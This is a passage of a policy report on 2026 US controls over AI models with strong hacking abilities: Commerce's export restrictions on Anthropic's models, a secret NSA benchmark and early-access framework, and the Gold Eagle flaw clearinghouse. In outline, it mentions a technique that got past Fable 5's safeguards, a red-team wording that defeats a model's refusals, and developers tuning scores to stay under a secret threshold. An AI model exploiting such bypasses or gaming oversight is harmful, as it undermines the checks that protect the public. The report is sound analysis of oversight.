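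The government's case is probably strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because giving someone the weights hands over the technology. It is much weaker for customers, who were nearly everyone the order affected. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the directive struck down. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left a court much less reason to decide the question.

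### How access came back

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26, he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to organizations on a list attached to his letter, including those organizations' foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the listed organizations as US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On June 30, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models.

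| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | Organizations on Commerce's list |
| July 1 | The public | A set of US organizations, while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government |

The last row suggests officials kept some influence even without a license requirement. Foreign Glasswing partners, some of which supply critical infrastructure, still had to wait for Mythos 5.

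Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. At a 1 percent failure rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. But Anthropic monitors for repeated attempts, and it reports that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. The new classifier also interrupts ordinary programming work more often for Fable 5's users.

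Lutnick announced on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). His June 30 letter lists Anthropic's three commitments: to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce can reinstate the license requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. Lawyers at Spencer Fane point out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

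Anthropic's announcement is more specific. The company promised to give designated agencies early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and to provide technical staff to help with the tests. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to share reports on attackers with them before publication. Finally, it said it would provide computing power for government research and take part in a new federal clearinghouse for software flaws.

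In some ways this goes further than the reporting rule Commerce proposed in 2024, which would have given officials test results but not the model. But that rule would have applied to every company above its thresholds, with published deadlines, while Anthropic's commitments bind only Anthropic and their exact terms are secret.

The directive may also have changed how other developers see the voluntary system. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June executive order. On the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. A developer can still refuse such a request, but the government might then restrict its models.

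### Who can use the models now

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The two are again the same model, but they still differ in who can use them. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit its help in risky areas. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that only vetted organizations can get the Mythos version. Security teams apply through the company's Cyber Verification Program, and biologists apply through a separate life sciences program. The security program has had three levels of access since October, and existing Glasswing members are moving to the one called Specialized Access.

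Millbrook's security team can therefore apply for access itself, which it could not easily have done in April. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor for misuse, so a utility might hesitate to send its network plans. Anthropic is preparing an alternative that would store the data on the customer's own systems.

Anthropic sets these rules and decides which utilities and software makers qualify. It has to keep revising the rules as its other models improve. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 5.5, which is not a Mythos model, scores 67.6 percent on a test of simulated cyberattacks, compared with 61.7 percent for Mythos 5.1. An export order that named only Mythos and Fable, as the June directive did, would not cover Opus 5.5.

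## Executive Order 14409: the classified benchmark and voluntary early access

Ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which was meant to give officials early access to such models with developers' consent. Under section 3, the NSA uses a classified test to decide which AI models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then let the government examine those models for up to 30 days before other outsiders get them. Officials finished a seven-page framework for this process in the summer of 2026 and have refused to release it. The little that has come out suggests officials have more influence over releases than the order's wording implies.

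### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to set up a benchmark and a framework in consultation with White House officials and NIST.

The benchmark is a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model is covered. The NSA director decides whether a model has reached that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defense officials.

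Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is developing would be covered. It can give the government access to a covered model, subject to rules on matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and insider threats. It can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", organizations that get a covered model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

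The order sets an access period of "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe it as the 30 days before public release, but the public might get the model on the same day as those partners or months later. Thirty days is a maximum, so a single day would satisfy the order. An earlier plan allowed 90 days, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

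Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 as the legal basis for a license, but section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. Commerce relied on export control law for its June 12 directive against Anthropic, so the directive did not breach the order, even if it was hard to reconcile with the order's cooperative tone. Section 5 also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that thought officials had turned the framework into a license would need some other legal ground to sue.

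### One model's path through the process

Suppose the developer of Alder, the invented model, finishes training it in early September. The developer wants to give 40 software makers and utilities access to Alder on October 20 and the public access on December 1.

The developer starts by asking the government whether Alder is covered. The order does not require this, and it does not specify how complete a model must be before the NSA can assess it. Without the developer's help, the NSA would have no normal way to test an unreleased model. It could test Alder after December 1, as any customer could, and designate it then, but early access would no longer be possible.

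The NSA then runs its benchmark. The order does not specify whether the developer has to turn off Alder's safeguards, how long the model gets or what tools it can use. These choices can determine whether Alder is covered. In the developer's tests, Alder reached the circuit breakers in 6 of 20 attempts, but it might reach them in 12 with better tools and more time. If the secret threshold were success in half of the attempts, Alder would be covered only with the better tools and extra time. The benchmark also measures only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered.

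If the NSA director designates Alder on September 18, its developer may never learn how Alder scored, because officials share assessments only "as appropriate". The order sets no deadline for the decision and no way to appeal it. It also leaves open whether an improved version needs a new assessment. This could matter a great deal, because a newer version of Mythos Preview soon passed a test that the original had failed. The order also provides no way for a designation to end. Downloadable models may match Alder within about half a year, and restricting Alder would then achieve much less.

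Government testers get access on September 20. The order does not specify which agencies' staff may use Alder, what they should look for, or whether they work on the developer's servers or receive a copy of the weights. If they discover on October 19 that Alder can disable a common brand of circuit breaker controller, the developer can still send the model to its partners the next day, because the order gives no one the power to extend the period. The order also does not require anyone to warn the controller's maker or Millbrook Electric, the invented utility. CISA and the Treasury would probably hear about the finding because they help run the process. The Department of Energy, which leads on the power grid, has no named role in section 3 and would find out only if someone decided to tell it.

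The developer and the government also have to choose the 40 partners. The order gives no criteria for choosing them and no way to settle a disagreement. Its text appears to let the developer include a Canadian utility even if officials object. Another section directs CISA to help local utilities and other small operators get access to covered models "where appropriate", but that does not entitle Millbrook to a place among the 40.

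### The model but not the test results

Section 3 covers access to developers' models, which the 2023 reporting requirement did not cover. Unlike that requirement, Section 3 does not require developers to submit any test results.

Alder's red team found a wording that gets past the model's refusals almost every time. Under section 3, the developer can hand over Alder without disclosing this, and government testers have at most 30 days to find the wording themselves. The testers may be better hackers than the developer's staff, and they don't have to rely on the company's own summary. But the developer has had longer to test Alder and knows its weak points, so officials would learn more in 30 days if they started from the developer's results.

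Officials may ask for developers' security test results. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that companies taking part could face "more probing questions about model architecture, training data, and red-teaming results". It made this prediction three weeks before officials finished the framework, so it does not show what the framework requires. If the questions are informal, a developer could give partial answers without anyone outside the discussions knowing.

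The Service also pointed out that federal systems that hold sensitive details about models could attract hackers. It said the process might miss a danger if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short.

### What officials have disclosed about the framework

On August 3, a White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Many observers had expected to read the framework because the order classifies only the benchmarking process. The official said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

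White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. Companies that were not invited did not learn what was in the framework, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026). The framework was still unpublished when CBS News checked on September 10.

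The government has not published a list of participants, and companies that attended a briefing may not be taking part. The best account of who is likely to be affected is *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report based on people familiar with the briefing. Those people expected the framework to apply to the most powerful models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought that Meta and SpaceX might not have to submit theirs. They also thought that companies and the White House might disagree about which models had "state-of-the-art" hacking abilities. A classified threshold makes such disagreements more likely because developers can't check for themselves whether their models meet it.

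The NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not identify the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The order's framework provides for access only to models above the threshold, so access to all models would be a much larger program.

Before the framework existed, officials dealt with companies one release at a time. They worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 widely on July 9, and Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to Forlini.

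It is also unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not respond. The answer affects the UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested several American models. If the institute counts as a trusted partner, a developer that follows the order would let American officials test a covered model up to 30 days before their British counterparts. The two governments' testers would then benefit less from checking each other's findings before a release.

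### Does the framework exempt open-weight models?

The order refers to "AI models" and bases coverage on their hacking ability. It makes no exception for open-weight models, although some commentary describes it as excluding them.

The claim seems to come from the August 4 briefing. Ramkumar reported that evening that the framework applied only to closed American models and exempted open models made by US companies. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) published a similar story in Politico the next morning, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which draws partly on the Journal, adds that the government might still review an exempt model later if its abilities jumped. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) also reported that the White House had told major developers about the exemption.

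The exemption probably existed in early August, either in the framework or in how officials explained it, but it may not have lasted. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a report that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models after all. In September, Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, still described the framework as covering models whose code is not public. The framework is unpublished, so these accounts cannot be checked against it.

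One practical reason for an exemption is that the framework manages a stage in which only selected partners have a model, and a developer that plans to publish its weights may not have such a stage. The administration also wants the world to adopt American open models. Nextgov pointed out that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, promoted them at a security conference on the same day that developers heard about the exemption.

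Security is a reason not to exempt open-weight models. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours of the June directive, but no company can recall weights that people have already downloaded. If Alder were an open-weight model, the weeks before its release would be the government's only chance to help utilities prepare. An exemption for American models has probably done little harm so far, because CAISI found that the best open-weight models for hacking were Chinese, and Chinese developers are unlikely to volunteer for NSA testing. It would do much more harm once an American open-weight model reached the threshold.

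### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. On September 1, it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments in federal court in Washington. The complaint refers to a "secret de facto regulatory regime," according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

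The White House science office soon released 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions: Michael Kratsios, who heads the office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer.

In September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework itself, the documents identifying trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms for joining Gold Eagle, the new federal clearinghouse for software flaws. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the records it had found, despite an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

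The refusal was more informative than the 132 pages because the government included an index of what it withheld, as Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) had asked. The table is based on the summary in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

| Withheld record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privilege |
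| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | Privilege |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming trusted partners (emails and one Commerce letter) | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The messages show that the government clears partners for access to covered models before release. According to the index, officials drew the partners from confidential customer lists sent to the National Cyber Director's office. This suggests that a developer submits a customer list and officials tell it which customers can have the model. If so, a utility's chances of early access depend first on whether it already does business with the developer. Millbrook buys its remote-access software from another company and has never been Alder's customer, so it might never be considered, however badly it needed help.

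Officials were approving partners by June 25, more than a month before the framework was complete. OpenAI began its limited release of GPT-5.6 on June 26, so some of the early messages probably concern that model.

On legal authority, the government pointed only to the draft order, which includes discussion involving the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. That does not prove that officials lack authority. They hardly need a special power to accept a model that a company offers, though they would need one to stop the company from releasing it.

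### Should the framework be secret?

In its letter to Protect Democracy, the government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is plausible for the benchmark, because its test questions would show foreign hackers which attacks worry the NSA most. Knowing the exact threshold would also help a developer that wanted to keep its model's score just below it.

The names of trusted partners are also sensitive, because a foreign intelligence service that could not steal Alder from its developer might try to break into one of the 40 partners instead. However, Anthropic named its outside launch partners when it announced Mythos Preview in April, so at least some companies were willing to accept the risk.

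The rest of the framework seems much less useful to an attacker. A Chinese hacker gains little from knowing how long the NSA takes to reach a decision or whether a developer can appeal. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organizations accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts but asked it to publish the standards, structure and operating details. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and said Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules.

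The official grounds for secrecy have also changed. In August, the White House official defended withholding unclassified material. In October, the government cited the national security exemption, which applies to properly classified records. Officials may have classified the framework in the meantime, or the version they discussed with companies may have left out the sensitive parts, in which case they could presumably publish that version. The privilege claim is also slightly odd, because the privilege exemption mainly protects advice and drafts within the government, and this was a finished document that officials had discussed with industry. But the exemption can also protect presidential communications, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the claims by early November.

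Publishing the procedure while withholding the test questions, the threshold and the partners' names would resolve most objections on both sides. The government says it cannot release any part of the seven pages separately. A judge may accept that, but no one has yet explained publicly why a rule about deadlines, for example, would have to stay secret.

### One agency sets the standard and applies it

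The NSA is well qualified for the job. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes it as the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to red-team the best models. The agency also knows more than a civilian laboratory about what foreign hackers can already do. But its director helps set the threshold and then decides which models have reached it, using tests that no outsider can check.

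The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody with the expertise to catch mistakes. Mistakes are likely near the threshold. Suppose a model is covered if it succeeds in at least 10 of 20 attempts. A model whose true success rate is 40 percent would reach 10 by luck in about a quarter of tests. If a second team made another 20 attempts and the NSA required at least 20 successes across all 40, the chance of wrongly designating this model would fall to about 13 percent.

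The Federation proposes that federally funded research and development centers assess the models as outside experts, with federal agencies still making the final decision. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government under agreements that restrict their other business. The government already uses a similar arrangement to approve cloud services. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does, so Millbrook could judge whether it was worth applying without NIST revealing who had been accepted.

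An extra assessor would take time and money. The Federation replies that the centers already have Defense Department contracts, secure facilities and technical staff, so the cost would be manageable. Time may be the bigger problem, because the order allows at most 30 days of access. Each additional team with access to an unreleased model also increases the risk of a leak.

The proposal also does more to secure independence from developers than from the NSA. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and a center that relies on the department's contracts might be reluctant to tell the agency that its threshold was badly chosen. Still, a second team could catch chance results and technical errors, which are probably more common than bad faith. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what a designation leads to. An occasional mistake would do little harm if a designation only led to voluntary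 testing, but a developer that could lose a product launch over a mistake would have good reason to want a second opinion.

### How voluntary is the framework?

In Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute points out that the NSA can label a model as covered whether or not the developer agrees. The developer then decides whether to give the government access.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this choice is no longer real. Its main example is OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, two weeks after Commerce restricted Anthropic's models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, which followed the next day. The center accepts that acting against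 Mythos may have been legitimate. It worries more that a president could use the same secret process to favor a business ally, or to give one political party a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

The delay lasted only 13 days, but Anthropic's experience would have made it hard for OpenAI to refuse. Industry executives told the Journal that bypassing the review would be risky, especially if a safety problem came to light afterwards. That risk puts pressure on developers even without threats. Alder's developer, for example, would look reckless if it declined a free NSA test and criminals then used the model to attack a power grid.

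On December 6, VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows their release. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the process to a secret regulatory regime. He did not name the models or explain whether their developers could have released them anyway, so his report does not prove that a licensing system exists. It suggests that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were not the only cases. Voluntary testing would not normally involve rejecting models.

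The same article describes the best public example of developers reporting a dangerous finding to the government. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and Commerce's testing center that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA then issued a public warning and specific guidance for companies. Unlike most test results officials have seen, this one led to advice that a bank or a utility could act on.

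Federal purchasing could make the framework harder to refuse. The limit at the end of section 3 prevents the section from being used to require a license, but it does not stop agencies from choosing whose products to buy. Three days after signing the order, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs defense and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum also requires these agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable and controllable, and it calls for work with industry on securing AI, which could include joint testing. Those instructions give agencies a reason to include early access in their contracts. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as having "mandatory implications"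 despite its voluntary form.

This argument is still mostly a forecast, since no published contract requires the seller to take part in the framework. Such a requirement would also have a reasonable defense, because the government is entitled to test what it buys and a company that dislikes the terms can sell to other customers. That defense is much weaker if the clause covers every model the developer makes, rather than only the version of Alder the agency is buying, because the government would then be using one purchase to control products it had no plans to buy. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over contract terms, which shows that officials are willing to use purchasing as leverage.

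Section 3 of the order does not entitle officials to a developer's own test results, but a purchasing contract could also require Alder's developer to hand over its red team's findings, including the wording that gets past the model's refusals.

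## Gold Eagle: the federal clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI

AI testing helps operators most directly when it finds flaws in software they already run. Executive Order 14409 called for a federal clearinghouse for reports of such flaws, and the administration launched it as Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026. By early December, the government had not published how many reports the clearinghouse had received, which companies were taking part or how many fixes had followed. Anthropic's figures for the flaws it has found suggest that fixes are far behind discoveries.

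### What section 2 of the order requires

Section 2, which the Federal Register prints in full, sets a 30-day deadline for most of its tasks. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) had to prioritize the cyber defense of its own systems, and a separate committee had to do the same for national security systems across the government. CISA had to issue binding directives and other guidance to protect civilian agencies. The White House budget office had to look for existing grant money that could fund applicants developing AI tools to find vulnerabilities.

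CISA's directives and guidance also had to make it easier for state and local authorities and infrastructure operators to get security tools, which can include covered frontier models. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but it provides no money for this. There is no public sign that a small hospital or utility has received such a model through CISA. CISA did not get full access to Mythos Preview until June. A hospital with no security staff would also need someone to run the model and act on what it found.

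Section 2(d) required the Treasury to form the clearinghouse in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is supposed to find and confirm vulnerabilities, decide which to fix first, help distribute the patches, and keep people from scanning the same software twice.

### CISA's three-day deadline

CISA issued its main directive, *BOD 26-04* (2026), on June 10, eight days after the order. It requires civilian federal agencies to fix known flaws by set deadlines. The deadline depends on whether outsiders can reach the affected machine, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether they could automate the whole attack, and whether the attack would give them total or partial control.

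If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether someone has already broken in. Tenable, a security company, reads the directive's table as applying this deadline to any flaw that attackers have exploited and that gives them total control. Other deadlines run as long as 60 days, and the least urgent flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. Agencies had 180 days, until December 7, 2026, to start meeting the deadlines. FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services, set the same date for cloud companies to follow matching rules (FedRAMP, 2026).

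Three days is very short compared with the median of 43 days that organizations took in 2025 to fully fix flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. They fully fixed only 26 percent of those flaws, down from 38 percent a year earlier, according to a Verizon report that CISA officials quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The officials also saw reason for optimism, because at one large agency only 1 percent of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60 percent could wait for an upgrade. The plan could work if agencies do postpone the minor repairs. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could keep up, and expected three-day deadlines to be frequent.

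In an early example from October, agencies had a Thursday deadline to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use. Attackers could use the flaws to take over government web servers without a password, according to *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The directive does not bind Millbrook Electric, the invented utility. CISA encourages private companies to follow it, and an information-sharing group passed it on to water utilities as advice, while power companies have their own patching rules. The directive is also not a plan for operational technology. Hackers attacked operational technology in the water sector in the summer of 2026, and in October a coalition was still urging CISA to write a directive on the federal government's own systems of this kind, according to Starks (2026), in *Here’s how experts think CISA should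 tell agencies to protect OT*.

CISA's guidance also does not cover flaws that have no patch, as the law firm Wiley points out in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Most flaws that AI models discover have no patch at first, so the directive does little about them until someone writes a fix.

### Who runs the clearinghouse

The Treasury houses Gold Eagle, with support from CISA and the Department of War, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Gold Eagle receives vulnerability reports through VINCE, a website that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs and CISA sponsors. The institute's CERT Coordination Center has handled such reports for decades. At the launch, the administration did not specify which agency would manage daily operations, how sensitive data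 would be protected or how the clearinghouse would fit with CISA's existing programs (SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026)).

In August, CISA described Gold Eagle as software that helps VINCE take in reports, check them and remove duplicates, according to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. That description is more modest than the White House's, which called Gold Eagle a "new operational model for cyber defense".

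The Treasury is a surprising choice to lead because it has little experience with software flaws, though it has close ties to the large banks, which were among the first companies to use Mythos. Alex Stamos, a security executive quoted in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), would rather restaff CISA, since Congress gave it the job of warning people about vulnerabilities. The Treasury's inexperience probably matters less for routine cases, which still go to the specialists at Carnegie Mellon. It could matter more in deciding whether a flaw in banking software or one in substation software gets attention first.

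### One flaw from discovery to repair

Alder, the invented model, found a flaw in the remote-access software at Millbrook's substations. Suppose that the flaw lets a stranger log in without a password by sending a specially written message, and that it is in an open-source component that five other software makers also use.

On day 1, the developer's staff confirm the flaw on a test machine and report it through VINCE, which anyone can use, with or without an account. They could have written directly to the volunteers who maintain the component, as most finders probably would. Private reports to open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, have reached record levels, according to *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026). But this flaw requires the volunteers and six companies to act together, and a national clearinghouse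 is meant for such cases.

Gold Eagle's software finds two earlier reports of the same flaw, from people using other AI models, and groups all three. The report meets CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure, which keeps a flaw private while the product's maker prepares a fix, so it becomes a case in VINCE. An analyst searches public records and old cases to check that the flaw is new, then puts the finder in touch with the companies and asks the companies to confirm the flaw. A laboratory can assess the technical impact if necessary. These steps come from a description of CISA's usual process in Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026).

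Next, engineers from government and industry decide how urgent the case is. They will probably rank it highly because an attacker could take over equipment at many utilities, but the government has not published its ranking criteria. The volunteers finish a fix on day 20. The six companies then need until day 45 to build it into their products and test it.

On day 45, everyone publishes at once. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* states that its goal is for the agency, the maker and the finder to disclose a flaw simultaneously. If one company had released its fix on day 30, attackers could have studied it and targeted customers of the other five. The flaw also gets a CVE number, which identifies it in the main public catalog, so that Millbrook can match the warning to its own equipment.

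Millbrook installs the fix on day 75, during a planned shutdown. Gold Eagle does not require it to act sooner. For the 30 days before that, the flaw is public and Millbrook's substations are still open to attack, so the most useful part of the announcement may be a temporary precaution, such as switching off remote access and sending crews to the substations instead.

A private warning before day 45 would have given Millbrook more time to prepare. In July, officials were still building a system to distribute information about flaws without leaking it. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, so an early warning sent to thousands of utilities would probably not stay secret for long.

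Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before it is announced. The security company Mandiant found in March 2026 that patches came an average of seven days after exploits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This average can combine very different cases. For example, it would be the same if attackers exploited one flaw 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after. Coordinated disclosure can protect people in the second case, but in the first the attackers already know about the flaw.

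### Far more reports than repairs

Gold Eagle publishes no counts, but Anthropic keeps a public tally of flaws its models have found. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has tracked the tally since the spring. The figures below come from his *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

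| Anthropic's count | Early September 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as disclosed to maintainers | 2,096 | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

In about two months, the number of disclosed flaws waiting for a fix grew by 2,991, while the ledger recorded only 15 more repairs.

The ledger probably understates the number of repairs. Anthropic didn't update it between late May and about the start of September, and some maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling the company. It also seems to omit much of what partners found and repaired in their own products, since Mythos found more flaws in Firefox alone than the ledger lists as fixed. Many of the reports were also only weeks old by November. But even if the true number of repairs were five times as high, most of the disclosed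 flaws would remain open.

False alarms do not seem to be the main cause. By November, outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94 percent of them. This supports Dan Lorenc, head of the security company Chainguard, who told Cybersecurity Dive that the worry about validating reports was "probably a bit outdated". Gold Eagle was built partly to solve the problem of validating reports.

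Removing duplicates could help more. Suppose Carnegie Mellon's analysts can handle 100 reports a week and 150 arrive. After 20 weeks, 1,000 reports are waiting, and a new one waits ten weeks. If a third of the reports are duplicates and software can remove them, no backlog forms. But the volunteers who maintain the code still have to write every fix, so with faster screening, reports may only reach them sooner.

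Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, thinks the clearinghouse could be valuable if it checks reports before they reach maintainers and gets the fixes to everyone affected. She warns that it can handle far less than all important software. Stamos sees no need for the government to step in, because companies have started their own programs. IBM and Red Hat have Lightwell, the Linux Foundation has Akrites and Chainguard has Athena.

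These programs bring together people who can write fixes, so the government would add little by competing with them. But it has better information than the companies about which systems foreign hackers want to break into. The Treasury and CISA could do something the companies can't easily do themselves by using that information to tell a volunteer which of 50 reported flaws to fix first and to tell Millbrook which patch to install immediately.

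### Money and staff

According to the White House's launch statement, Gold Eagle uses the government's "existing authorities and resources", so it apparently came with no new money. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center did not have the funding for enough analysts, and that reports could sit for weeks or months. The nonprofit that runs the CVE catalog, on which almost every later step depends, nearly lost crucial federal funding in 2025.

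CISA has stopped publishing weekly summaries of new vulnerabilities and now focuses on helping companies identify the important ones, according to Geller (2026), in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*. This is reasonable given the flood of reports, because a small utility can't read a list of thousands. But ranking vulnerabilities takes more judgment than listing them, and staffing cuts have left CISA with fewer people to do it. Its vulnerability response chief, Lindsey Cerkovnik, also planned to start a new job in November, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*.

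### Why a company might not share

A large collection of unpatched flaws would be very useful to an attacker. Moussouris asked why an attacker would break into more than a thousand software projects "if you can hit the bug jackpot all in one place". Most finders will probably keep reporting to maintainers directly, which would limit the damage from a theft, but the cases that reach VINCE are likely to be among the most serious. The clearinghouse could reduce the risk by leaving working exploits with the finder and storing only what analysts need to coordinate a repair.

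Some finders may also worry about the NSA, which the Treasury had to consult when it set up the clearinghouse. The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so it could have a reason to want a flaw left unfixed. Neither the order nor the launch statement commits officials to passing on every reported flaw for repair.

Companies also have legal worries. If the maker of Millbrook's remote-access software reports its own flaw and criminals exploit it before the fix is ready, customers might use the report in court as evidence that the company knew about the flaw. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that there was little detail about how the law would protect companies that report voluntarily.

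The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides the main protection, shielding companies from some lawsuits over the information they share. In February 2026, Congress extended it only through the end of September. At the July launch, a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without a further extension. The administration wanted ten more years. Short extensions are a problem even if Congress keeps renewing the law, because companies must decide now whether to share information that a court may examine years later.

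A company also can't easily find out whom it would be sharing with. The government has not named the participants. Anthropic has said it will take part, but the launch statement refers only to open-source partners and critical infrastructure companies. Protect Democracy asked for the terms of joining in a records request but did not get them. Unpatched flaws must be kept secret, but the membership terms would be of little use to a hacker, and publishing them might bring in more members.

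### The November 2026 outages

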